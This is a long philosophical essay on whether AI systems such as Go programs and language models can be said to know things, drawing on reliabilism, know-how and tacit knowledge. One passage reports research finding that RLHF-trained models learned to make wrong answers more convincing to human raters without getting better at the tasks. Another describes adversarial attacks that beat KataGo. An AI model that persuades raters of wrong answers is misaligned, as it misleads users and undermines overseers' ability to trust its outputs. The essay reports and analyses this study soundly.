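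Sharon Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is narrower and harder to answer. She accepts that evolution could have favoured true beliefs about predators and fires, because a false belief about a fire gets people burned. But people who believed they ought to look after their children left more descendants, which explains why that belief spread whether or not there is an independent fact about what we ought to do. Street concludes that anyone who believes in such facts must either treat our grasp of them as a coincidence or defend a poor scientific explanation of it.

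Street's argument suggests a useful question about reward training: would the system have scored worse if the state had been false? For AlphaGo Zero's estimate of the result, the answer is yes. Its training reduces the squared difference between the estimate $v$ and the result $z$, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-v)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(z) + \left(\mathbb{E}[z]-v\right)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the estimate $v$, so the error is smallest when $v$ equals the average result. If the player to move wins 70% of the games from positions of some type, the average of the $+1$s and $-1$s is 0.4, and training pushes the estimate towards 0.4. This is the true average for games the program plays against itself, but other opponents may play differently.

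Ratings by people are a less direct measure. Let $c$ be the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. Raters approve a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, so the overall approval rate is

$$ca + (1-c)b.$$

If half the answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 60%. Training could raise it to 70% without making any more answers correct, by making the wrong ones convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them.

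Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the known solutions. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

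These were small models even for 2024, and the judges were in a hurry. Where a task allows automatic checks, they avoid much of the problem because a persuasive style doesn't influence them. But each check covers only what its designer thought to test. The third premise is therefore plausible for AlphaGo Zero's estimates, while its plausibility for a chatbot's answers depends on the subject and on how well the raters could tell what was true.

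### Reliable over which positions

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly from self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained by reward solely to beat KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it did not play Go well in general.

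The opponent's most effective attack was to let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of stones, and then surround the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer save it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat the program consistently without a computer's help.

A later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tried three defences: training on positions from such attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it, and most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring. These results concern the programs of 2023 and 2024 and don't show that the weakness is permanent.

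KataGo shows why reliabilists need to specify which kind of judgement they are measuring. Suppose it judges that one of its groups, a large ring, is safe. It is then assessing a position against a strong human, assessing a legal position, and assessing a large ring. Its reliability is excellent under the first description and terrible under the last. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to solve it.

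More testing doesn't solve the problem. If a program gets through $n$ independent games without a certain type of blunder, we can be 95% confident that its true blunder rate $p$ is below the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly } p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean games would put the rate below about 0.3%. But that bound holds only for games that arise in the same way as the thousand, and an attacker looks for games that don't.

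Statisticians deal with this by stating a range of cases in advance. Lin uses the example of a test of some hypothesis $H$. The test achieves a significance level of $\alpha$, typically 5%, if

$$P_\theta(\text{the test rejects } H) \leq \alpha \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta \text{ in which } H \text{ is true.}$$

Each $\theta$ is one way the world might be, and $\Theta$ is the set of all the ways under consideration. If a scientist is testing a hypothesis about the proportion of red marbles in an urn and knows that the urn contains exactly 100 marbles, $\Theta$ has 101 members. If she knows only that the urn contains at most 100, $\Theta$ has more. The test must be reliable in every case, not just on average.

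Lin thinks we should read $\Theta$ as the cases compatible with what the investigators take for granted. He calls this view *internalist reliabilism*, because investigators can then assess a method from their own point of view. A tournament organiser who takes for granted that everyone will play normal Go can rely on KataGo, but one who expects attackers has to include ring positions in $\Theta$, which makes the worst case very bad.

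This is a sensible account of when people should trust a program, but it doesn't settle what the program knows. KataGo takes nothing for granted in the relevant sense, and it would be odd if its estimates became knowledge when a tournament organiser changed her mind. James Beebe suggested a better approach for this purpose in 2004, which is to start with the procedure that produced the belief and then divide its outputs by whatever affects their reliability. Large rings affect it, so judgements about them form a separate class. KataGo could then know that an ordinary group is safe, yet fail to know that a ring is safe even when it is. We treat people the same way, since we accept that someone who always misjudges the lines in an optical illusion can still see that the door is open.

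Beebe's method has to stop dividing cases at some point, because ever finer divisions would eventually put each judgement in a class of its own, with a reliability of either 0% or 100%. It also requires us to know which features matter, and nobody had thought of rings until an attacker found them. Image classifiers can fail in similarly unexpected ways. Otsuka mentions a network that labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone had altered it too slightly for people to notice. He suggests that such a network may identify pandas by a different pattern from ours, one that has given the same answers so far.

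Scientists have also run into trouble by relying on methods they didn't examine. Otsuka describes how software made statistical tests so easy to run that researchers could enter their data and publish whatever passed, without checking the assumptions the tests' reliability depended on. He partly blames this for the large number of published results that other scientists couldn't reproduce. Similarly, if a developer reports that a system is 99% accurate without saying on which cases, people may rely on it without checking whether that figure applies to theirs.

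### Whether the tool or its user has the knowledge

A working clock is reliable, but nobody thinks it knows the time. Almotahari (2025) suggests in a footnote to *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that language models might be similar. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells us something, and an indicator, from which we can tell something. If a chatbot is an indicator, its users may gain knowledge from it that it lacks.

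In *From task structures to world models* (2024), Yildirim and Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they display by producing suitable text in a range of tasks, and possibly some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject both proposals in *LLMs don't know anything*. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because people need knowledge to make and use these tools, but the tools have no tasks of their own. In their view, a language model also performs only our tasks, so the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it.

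Goddu and colleagues add that prediction can't provide an understanding of causes. Someone watching coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, and then green again could soon predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would make it stop. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a bar brings food.

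That objection is much weaker against reward training, because an argument about the limits of passive prediction doesn't apply to a system that has learned from the results of its own actions. AlphaGo Zero made moves and learned from what happened, and a reward-trained language model has also had its own answers tested. This doesn't guarantee that either of them understands causes, since a habit can form in the same way.

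Being a tool doesn't seem to rule out knowledge either. A blind man uses his guide dog to get home, and the dog knows the way. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise a related inference, that because a language model completes text, it *just* completes text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also money. Goddu and colleagues go beyond this inference by saying what a language model lacks. The dog has places it wants to go, whereas in their view a language model wants nothing and isn't an agent at all. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a knower must have purposes of its own.

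Attributing all the knowledge to a system's makers and users is also awkward. Before anyone had studied TD-Gammon's opening moves, neither Tesauro nor the experts knew that slotting was a mistake, but the program already avoided it. Someone who denies that the program knew this must say that nobody did, and that its weights contained only information, as a tree's rings record its age before anyone counts them. This position is coherent, but it implies that a system can contain an important discovery that nobody yet knows.

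Reliabilists can say that the clock knows nothing because it has no beliefs. One mark of a belief is that it can serve different aims. My belief that the bridge is closed helps me if I want to cross the river, and also if I want an excuse for being late. AlphaGo Zero's estimates have this feature to some extent, because its search could use them to lose as well as to win. Its move probabilities are more like a habit. Even the estimates fall short of ordinary beliefs, because they concern only Go and stop responding to new results once training ends. They are beliefs only in a thin sense, and the fourth premise is true only if that sense is enough.

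Cappelen and Dever think that language models have much more than a disposition without reasons. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent whose evidence justifies its beliefs. They don't count its strange mistakes against this, because children also make things up and nobody doubts that children have minds. Goddu and colleagues would not accept the starting point. They describe ChatGPT as a pretend subject that real subjects built to seem real, and a good enough pretence would produce the same observations.

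In the master's thesis *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* (University of Vienna), Thalmann (2026) attributes the main competence to the human practice of training, testing and correcting a network. If people have set up that practice well, the network's outputs can carry knowledge. This resembles Norman's notebook, where the hunches come from one place and the reasons to trust them from another. Thalmann's account works well for a medical system that doctors monitor, but it is less useful for explaining why one network succeeds where another fails under the same supervision. To explain that, we have to look at what the network itself has learned.

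### Animal knowledge or know-how

Jun Otsuka and Donald Gillies both accept that trained networks have one kind of knowledge and doubt that they have another. In *Thinking About Statistics* (2023), Otsuka uses Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. He finds it hard to deny that deep learning models already have some form of animal knowledge, but considers it unclear whether they have reflective knowledge or ever will. Gillies quotes this assessment in *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024).

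Gillies doesn't like the word "animal" because the skills he has in mind include speaking a language and playing chess. He prefers *know-how*, a term he adapts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He argues that networks can recognise images, translate and play Go, that these abilities are know-how in people, and that people often can't explain them either. We can usually find out whether someone has know-how just by asking for a demonstration.

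He contrasts know-how with *knowledge with a rationale*, which is supported by an explanatory theory. The ancient Greeks and Romans observed many times that day and night follow each other within every twenty-four hours. None of them had been to the Arctic, where this isn't true for part of the year. The theory that the Earth rotates on a tilted axis explains both the pattern and where it fails. Newton's physics connects this theory to evidence about tides and pendulums, which had once seemed unrelated to sunrise.

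Causal knowledge gets its rationale in a similar way. In a seven-country study begun in 1958, Ancel Keys found a correlation of 0.84 between the share of saturated fat in diets and deaths from coronary heart disease. The Japanese ate little saturated fat and had few such deaths, but their genes might have been protecting them. Keys could test this using Japanese people who had moved to the United States and adopted an American diet. Their rates of heart disease were close to those of other Americans. Later work on how cholesterol damages arteries extended the claim to strokes. Gillies points out that each step placed the original correlation within a wider body of theory.

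People can't easily do this with a result they don't understand. Gillies discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicted many illnesses from medical records better than its competitors, but was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient had been tested revealed little about their health. As the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued, the network seemed to be relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of disease. People could work this out because they understood the training data. Gillies accepts that such background knowledge provides part of a rationale, though usually less than a theory would.

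Know-how is enough for some purposes. A translator can correct a machine's odd mistakes, and a Go player may only want a strong opponent. But a judge has to justify a verdict in a form a higher court can examine. Gillies makes the same point about a network that selects job applicants, because a rejected candidate may go to court and the network may have learned prejudices from earlier decisions.

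Someone else can also supply the rationale later. Backgammon experts eventually explained why TD-Gammon was right about the 17 point, and their explanation did not change the program. When Gillies says that deep learning generally doesn't provide knowledge with a rationale, he is describing what people can do with its results at a given time, rather than what the network can do for itself.

He considers reflective knowledge close to knowledge with a rationale, but it helps to separate the two for machines, because understanding how a choice came about differs from understanding why it is right. A Go program could get a theory of why its move was good from a textbook, but might still have chosen the move for some other reason.

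The following table applies each view to a system that performs reliably in its field but can't give reasons.

| View | Does the system know? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | No, unless it has evidence that is available to it | Being reliable doesn't give the system a reason |
| Reliabilism | Yes, if it has beliefs, and only where it is reliable: for KataGo, on ordinary groups but not on large rings | The process usually yields truth there |
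| Reliabilism with Lyons's condition | Probably, with the same limits | The ability came from learning and not from an implant |
| Sosa's animal knowledge | Yes, if it is right because of its competence; Otsuka agrees for deep learning | The horse classifier fails, because it relied on watermarks |
| Sosa's reflective knowledge | Not on this evidence; Otsuka leaves it open | Success doesn't show that the system understands where its judgement came from |
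| Know-how, according to Gillies | Yes | It does what we call know-how in people |
| Knowledge with a rationale, according to Gillies | Generally no | No theory explains why its results hold and where they fail |
| The tool view of Goddu and colleagues | No, though its makers and users may | It isn't an agent and has no purposes of its own |
| The practice view of Thalmann | Only in a thin sense | The main competence lies with the people who train, test and correct it |
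| The agent view of Cappelen and Dever | Yes, if it is a language model such as ChatGPT | It has beliefs, and evidence that justifies them |

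## Know-how and tacit knowledge

Gillies credits trained networks with know-how, the kind of knowledge a swimmer has even if she can't describe what her arms and legs do. Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge or only knowledge of certain facts, and a Go program might have know-how on one view but not on the other.

### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle made famous the distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that people act intelligently by consulting a rule and then obeying it. On that view, a cook would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. Ryle argued that this leads to an infinite regress.

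1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks of a rule for it.
2. Thinking of a rule is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly, for instance by picking a rule that doesn't fit the case.
3. To do it intelligently, the agent would first have to think of a rule for choosing rules.
4. That thought would need a further rule, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

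People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle concluded that know-how is a set of dispositions and can't be reduced to knowledge of facts. He described a boy who learns chess without hearing the rules, by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they allow. This is a lot like reward training, and the boy ends up playing correctly but still can't state the rules.

Ryle distinguished know-how from other dispositions, such as habits. A habit repeats the same performance, whereas a skilled person keeps learning from earlier performances and adjusts the next one. A program whose training has ended meets this standard only in part. KataGo kept losing to the same ring attack because its weights did not change between games, but within a game its search let it respond sensibly to new positions.

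Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that know-how is knowledge of facts after all. To know where the station is, one must know of some place that the station is there. By analogy, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding $w$,

$$\text{Hannah knows that } w \text{ is a way for her to ride a bicycle.}$$

She must also think of $w$ in what they call a practical way. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle could point at a cyclist and correctly believe that this is a way for her to ride too, but she would still fall off. Critics have complained that nobody has explained what it means to think of something in this way. If it just means being able to do the thing, it is Ryle's know-how under another name.

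Stanley and Williamson avoid the regress because using a fact doesn't require thinking about it first. A woman who turns a doorknob on her way out uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, without saying so to herself. They also deny that know-how is the same as ability, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

Neither view requires the performer to be able to explain anything. Ryle would judge a program by how well it copes with varied conditions. Stanley and Williamson would also require it to know a fact, which means having a state that is about the task and isn't right by luck. They imagine a student pilot whose instructor tries to mislead him but, through incompetence, gives him perfect advice. They think that, in a good sense, the student doesn't know how to fly. AlphaGo Zero's estimate of who will win is a reasonable candidate for the required state because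 it concerns how games from a position turn out. A bare tendency to play a certain move is a much weaker candidate.

### Who could put it into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, thought that much human knowledge is hard to put into words. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observes that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to staying on the road, and she relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. If she attended to the movements instead, she would ride worse.

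Someone else may be able to say what she can't. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave a rule for balancing, which is to steer towards the side on which you are falling, in a curve that gets tighter as your speed drops. In simplified physics, the radius $r$ of the curve is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the angle of lean and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At a lean of three degrees, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 49 metres, and at half that speed, about 12 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

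In another of Polanyi's examples, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. They could not have described the twitch however much they were questioned, but the experimenters could, because they had amplified the muscle's electrical activity a million times.

Knowledge that nobody could put into words is much harder to find. Polanyi argues that instructions always leave a gap, which the learner has to bridge by working out how to apply them. That is true even of instructions for assembling a bookcase, so the gap doesn't show that a skill is beyond words. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger candidate, regime-bound knowledge. A new question can bring out some tacit knowledge without destroying it, but regime-bound knowledge disappears when someone makes it explicit, as a pianist falters when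 she attends to her fingers. Yet she could watch a recording afterwards and describe what her fingers did. Her difficulty in playing and describing at the same time doesn't prove that words can't capture the skill.

Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge guides discovery, because a scientist must sense where an answer lies before she can state it. Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a search needs only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognise a solution, guided by rules of thumb that people can write down. Chuma and colleagues think that programs such as AlphaGo show that Simon was right about generating and testing but wrong about the rules of thumb, because these programs guide their search with learned valuations that nobody can state. It would be safer to say that nobody has yet stated them in full, since researchers have extracted some concepts from a chess program.

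Engineers sometimes create the problem by training a network to follow rules that people already know but the network then can't state. A column in Communications of the ACM criticizes companies for turning written procedures into training data so that a network can learn them, and researchers for training a network on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple.

### Sorting chicks

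The best-known example of a skill that people have but cannot explain is telling the sex of newly hatched chicks. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) writes that experts say they simply look at a chick's rear end and see which sex it is.

They learn by feedback. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed professionals who had trained by sorting live birds while experts checked the results. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake. With accuracy $p$, the average pay per chick was therefore

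$$p - 35(1-p) = 36p - 35 \text{ cents},$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds 97.2%. The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% in about two and a half months, but had needed years to master the rare types.

Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important area on a set of pictures. He circled the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. The researchers noticed that it bulged in males and was flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

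They then gave 36 students and academics 18 pictures to sort, half of them of males. About half of these novices then spent around a minute reading a sheet with instructions on where to find the bead. The sheet compared the male's bead to a ball or watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flat. All the novices then sorted the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also took the test.

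| Group | Correct at first | Correct on the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | Not tested again |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that both groups were now relying on much the same feature, although some errors may have come from misleading photographs. All five professionals mistook one female for a male when her bead looked convex in the picture.

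A minute of reading did not give novices the full skill of a professional. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types. Professionals reported over 99% accuracy with live birds, which they can squeeze gently to see how the bead changes shape, but Biederman and Shiffrar did not test handling. They also suspect that experts recognise some rare types individually, because the bead's shape isn't always visible. The skill therefore seems to include both a simple rule for ordinary chicks and a memory of many unusual ones.

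The experts could explain a little of their skill, since some of them called the males round and the females pointy. None of them remembered seeing a diagram during training. A skill can go unexplained for decades mainly because nobody has asked the right questions and put the answer in a diagram.

### Running a sugar factory

The psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent studied skills that people acquired in the laboratory. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), participants ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers on each turn, and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the underlying rule:

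$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + R_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is the new output in thousands of tons, $P_{t-1}$ is the previous output, $W_t$ is the number of workers in hundreds, and $R_t$ is randomly $-1$, 0 or 1. The obvious strategy of finding a good number of workers and sticking to it works badly. If output is 6,000 tons and the manager keeps 900 workers, then apart from the random element, output jumps to 12,000, falls back to 6,000 and keeps alternating. A good manager chooses a number halfway between the last output and the target, so 750 would be ideal after an output of 6,000.

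Practice made participants better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control. The explanation improved their control only when they also talked through their decisions as they worked. Berry and Broadbent found the same pattern with a simulated person whose friendliness depended on how friendly the participant was.

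Berry and Broadbent appeared to have found knowledge that people could use but not state. Later researchers suspected that the questions had tested the wrong knowledge. Dienes and Fahey (1995) found evidence that participants responded well mainly in situations they had met before, as if they had memorised which workforce size had succeeded in each. Someone relying on such memories has no general rule to report. In the same year, Buchner, Funke and Berry pointed out that good managers stay close to the target and so see less of how the factory behaves in other situations. They may do badly on questions about those situations because they have never been in them.

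Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) used a more generous test, in which participants gave advice to newcomers. After enough practice, their advice helped, although it lagged behind their own improvement. The gap between what participants could do and what they could explain was real, but smaller than the written questions had suggested. A fair test has to include questions about whatever guides the performance. If a system has stored a thousand separate cases, it will fail to state a rule because it has none, rather than because it has one it can't express.

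### Between written rules and mere conformity

The philosopher Martin Davies made that difference precise in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). In a strong sense, a program knows a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. In a weak sense, any system whose behaviour fits a rule knows it, even one that has memorised every answer. Davies proposed a middle notion, tacit knowledge, in which the system doesn't store the rule but a single mechanism inside it produces the behaviour that fits the rule.

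Budding explains his three conditions with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Suppose it completes five differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and five about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin".

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must stand for something. These do, because the prompts are about landmarks and the outputs name cities.
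- *Causal systematicity.* One component must produce the answer to all five Eiffel Tower prompts, and another must produce the answer to the five Brandenburg Gate prompts. A network with ten separate routes gives the same answers but fails this condition.
- *Syntactic structure.* The Eiffel Tower prompts must share some physical property inside the network that brings their common component into play. A single unit that became active at every mention of the tower would do. "Syntax" here has nothing to do with grammar.

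An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by changing parts of them. If she changes the shared component so that it produces "Rome", all five answers about the tower change. In the network with ten routes, changing one route changes only one answer. This method also answers W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of several rules guides a speaker if all of them fit what the speaker says. Two such rules may require different components, which an experimenter can look for.

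Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge of this kind. These networks represent a word as a pattern over many units, and the pattern varies with the surrounding words, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, they may not all reach the same component. One objection to Davies's criterion is that it puts such a network in the same class as a look-up table, although the network, unlike the table, may handle new sentences.

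### Whether language models meet the conditions

Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, and that language models are built to make them similar. Their embedding layer turns each word into a long list of numbers, and training gives words with similar meanings similar lists. Suppose two mentions of the Eiffel Tower have the patterns $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, 0.3)$, and the Brandenburg Gate has $(0.1, 0.9)$. A component that switches on when the first number exceeds 0.5 switches on for both mentions of the tower but not for the gate. A first number above 0.5 could count as the shared property Davies asked for, in which case Budding has weakened his condition less than she thinks.

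Her evidence for a common component comes from Meng and colleagues (2022). They disrupted a language model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see what brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in another city by changing weights in those layers. The change usually held when prompts were reworded and mostly left other facts alone, as causal systematicity would predict.

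However, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other layers worked about as well. So an edit might override the process that normally produces the answer without showing where in the network that process happens. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and adds that one fact may be spread over several layers.

These experiments concern text prediction, but the same test applies to reward-trained systems. The Sokoban agent's plans pass part of it, because researchers could read them in the same way across thousands of positions and steer the agent by changing them. Nobody has shown whether one component produced all of TD-Gammon's preferences for the 17 point or whether the program had learned many separate cases.

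Even a system that meets all three conditions may not have knowledge in the ordinary sense. Budding raises two objections and sets them aside. The first is that knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is, whereas a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without any of the concepts a linguist would use to state it. The second is that beliefs are available for many purposes, while a grammatical rule helps only with language.

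The second objection has less force against a stored fact than against a rule of grammar. After one edit changed the Eiffel Tower's stored location to Berlin, the model also described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the same state was used for directions as well as for the original question. That is still a narrow range of uses. Davies's conditions also don't require the state to be true or reliable, and a network could meet them all for the rule that the tower is in Rome. The conditions identify what guides the behaviour, but a theory such as reliabilism is needed to decide whether it is knowledge.

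### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by why it is tacit. *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes an early type of laser that failed if a heavy capacitor sat on the bench, because the wire to it was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor above the laser, often without knowing why this mattered. The reason became common knowledge only later.

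*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins thinks people can make it explicit by building a machine that performs the same skill. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, objects that reproducing a skill in a neural network doesn't make it explicit, because the network's inner layers are also too complex to describe. He is right about trained machines, since an engineer could reward a robot for staying upright until it rode well and still learn very little about how it balances.

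*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins's example was driving in traffic, and he argued in 2010 that computers would not manage it. Lowney points out that self-driving cars now do, although he thinks the underlying distinction still holds.

Collins and Thorne apply the idea to science. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor that attacked their standard method. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the style was wrong, and that attacks on relativity were outdated. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements mainly through conversations within small groups of experts, which language models can't join.

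They also tested 20 language models in April 2025 with a variation on a famous puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat, and keeping the first box wins a goat two times in three. Every model recommended switching without considering that the survivors might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers used did consider it.

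Those totals make the comparison look stronger than it is. The researchers discarded four other human replies, including a bare "yes", which matches what the models recommended. They also explained the original puzzle to the human participants first, which may have encouraged the participants to look for a difference. The models are now well out of date. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once people had discussed the new version in writing, as had already happened with a version in which the doors were made of glass. A later success on this puzzle would therefore not count against their view, and a fair test would need a new puzzle each time.

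One reply to Collins is that human writing already carries much collective knowledge. Collins himself distinguishes a salute, which a person can repeat exactly, from a greeting, which must change with the social situation or it will seem rude or mad. Language models adjust their greetings to suit a bereaved customer or an old friend, although nobody gave them a complete set of rules for this. Collins and Thorne accept that neural networks come much closer to being embedded in society than earlier AI did, and that models might pick up some of the physicists' criteria from text. They doubt that physicists would trust such criteria, because statistics drawn from past writing would count against any radical new idea.

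Reward training can also give a model some of a community's unwritten judgement. People who rate a chatbot's replies can mark one as tactless without being able to say what tact requires, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply they preferred. But the model learns the raters' judgement, and the raters are unlikely to be specialists in a field such as gravitational-wave physics.

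Collins and Thorne go further and claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. A recent result in mathematics contradicts this. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which was found with an AI model and can be verified by a short calculation. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute where a field's methods are completely settled, and checking a calculation is about as settled as a method can be. But no calculation can decide whether a new idea in physics deserves attention, and the only available test is the judgement of other physicists.

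Chuma and colleagues recount the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI-generated results, even correct ones, often come from people who can't answer questions about them or give talks on them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow. These mathematicians are in the opposite position to Polanyi's cyclist, since they can state the result but don't understand it well enough to discuss it.

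## What language models can report about dispositions they have learned

Unlike professional chick sexers, who could say very little about their skill, language models will describe their own behaviour at length whether or not the description is true. A model that reports giving a lot of weight to price when it compares flats may have some access to how it chooses, or it may only be repeating the common view that buyers care about price.

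To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a disposition that the model learned in training and that common sense would not suggest. She has to measure it from the model's behaviour and ask about it in a separate conversation, so that the model can't infer the answer from its own choices. She also needs to know how well a generic guess would do.

### Fictional shoppers with random tastes

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, built a test of this kind. They gave each of 100 fictional characters something to choose, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, and described every option by five features. For each character they drew five random preference weights between −100 and 100. An option with feature values $x_i$ then has the score

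$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the preference weight on feature $i$ and the fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Samsa's weight is −80 for noise and +20 for price, so that he dislikes noise and, oddly, likes paying more. If two machines differ only in these features, one at 0.9 for noise and 0.2 for price scores −68, and one at 0.3 and 0.8 scores −8. Samsa takes the second.

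Atkinson and colleagues showed thousands of such choices to Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion network weights that anyone can download. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, to predict each character's choice. The training data never included the preference weights.

This gives three lists of five numbers for each character. The target list $p$ is the one the experimenters drew, $\hat p$ is the list that best explains the model's choices between new options, and $\tilde p$ is the list the model gives when asked how heavily it weighs each feature. Two correlations summarise them:

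$$\text{decision performance} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p).$$

A correlation of 1 means two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A report is *faithful* if it matches what the model does, even if the model has learned the wrong preferences.

| Saved version of the model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
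|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's reports accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in its actual preferences at the earlier checkpoint and 69% at the later one, as measured by the squared correlation between the two. Training neither rewarded such reports nor included examples of them.

Accurate reporting depended heavily on model size. Versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion network weights learned to choose about equally well but did not learn to report why, and the reports of two of them somewhat contradicted their choices. In the Gemma 4 family, only the version with 31 billion weights gave accurate reports, and only in some training runs. Its reports improved along with its choices instead of long afterwards, so the delay seen in Qwen3 does not occur in every model.

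### Where the network stores a preference

A language model passes its activations, the numbers its units produce, through a stack of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have passed on. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's changes from one layer after another to find where the learned preferences disappeared. They disappeared five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports than in the version with poor ones.

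A language model may be able to describe a learned preference only if the preference is stored before the layers that turn internal information into words. If so, a preference stored after those layers could still affect the model's choice between two washing machines, but it would come too late for the model to describe it.

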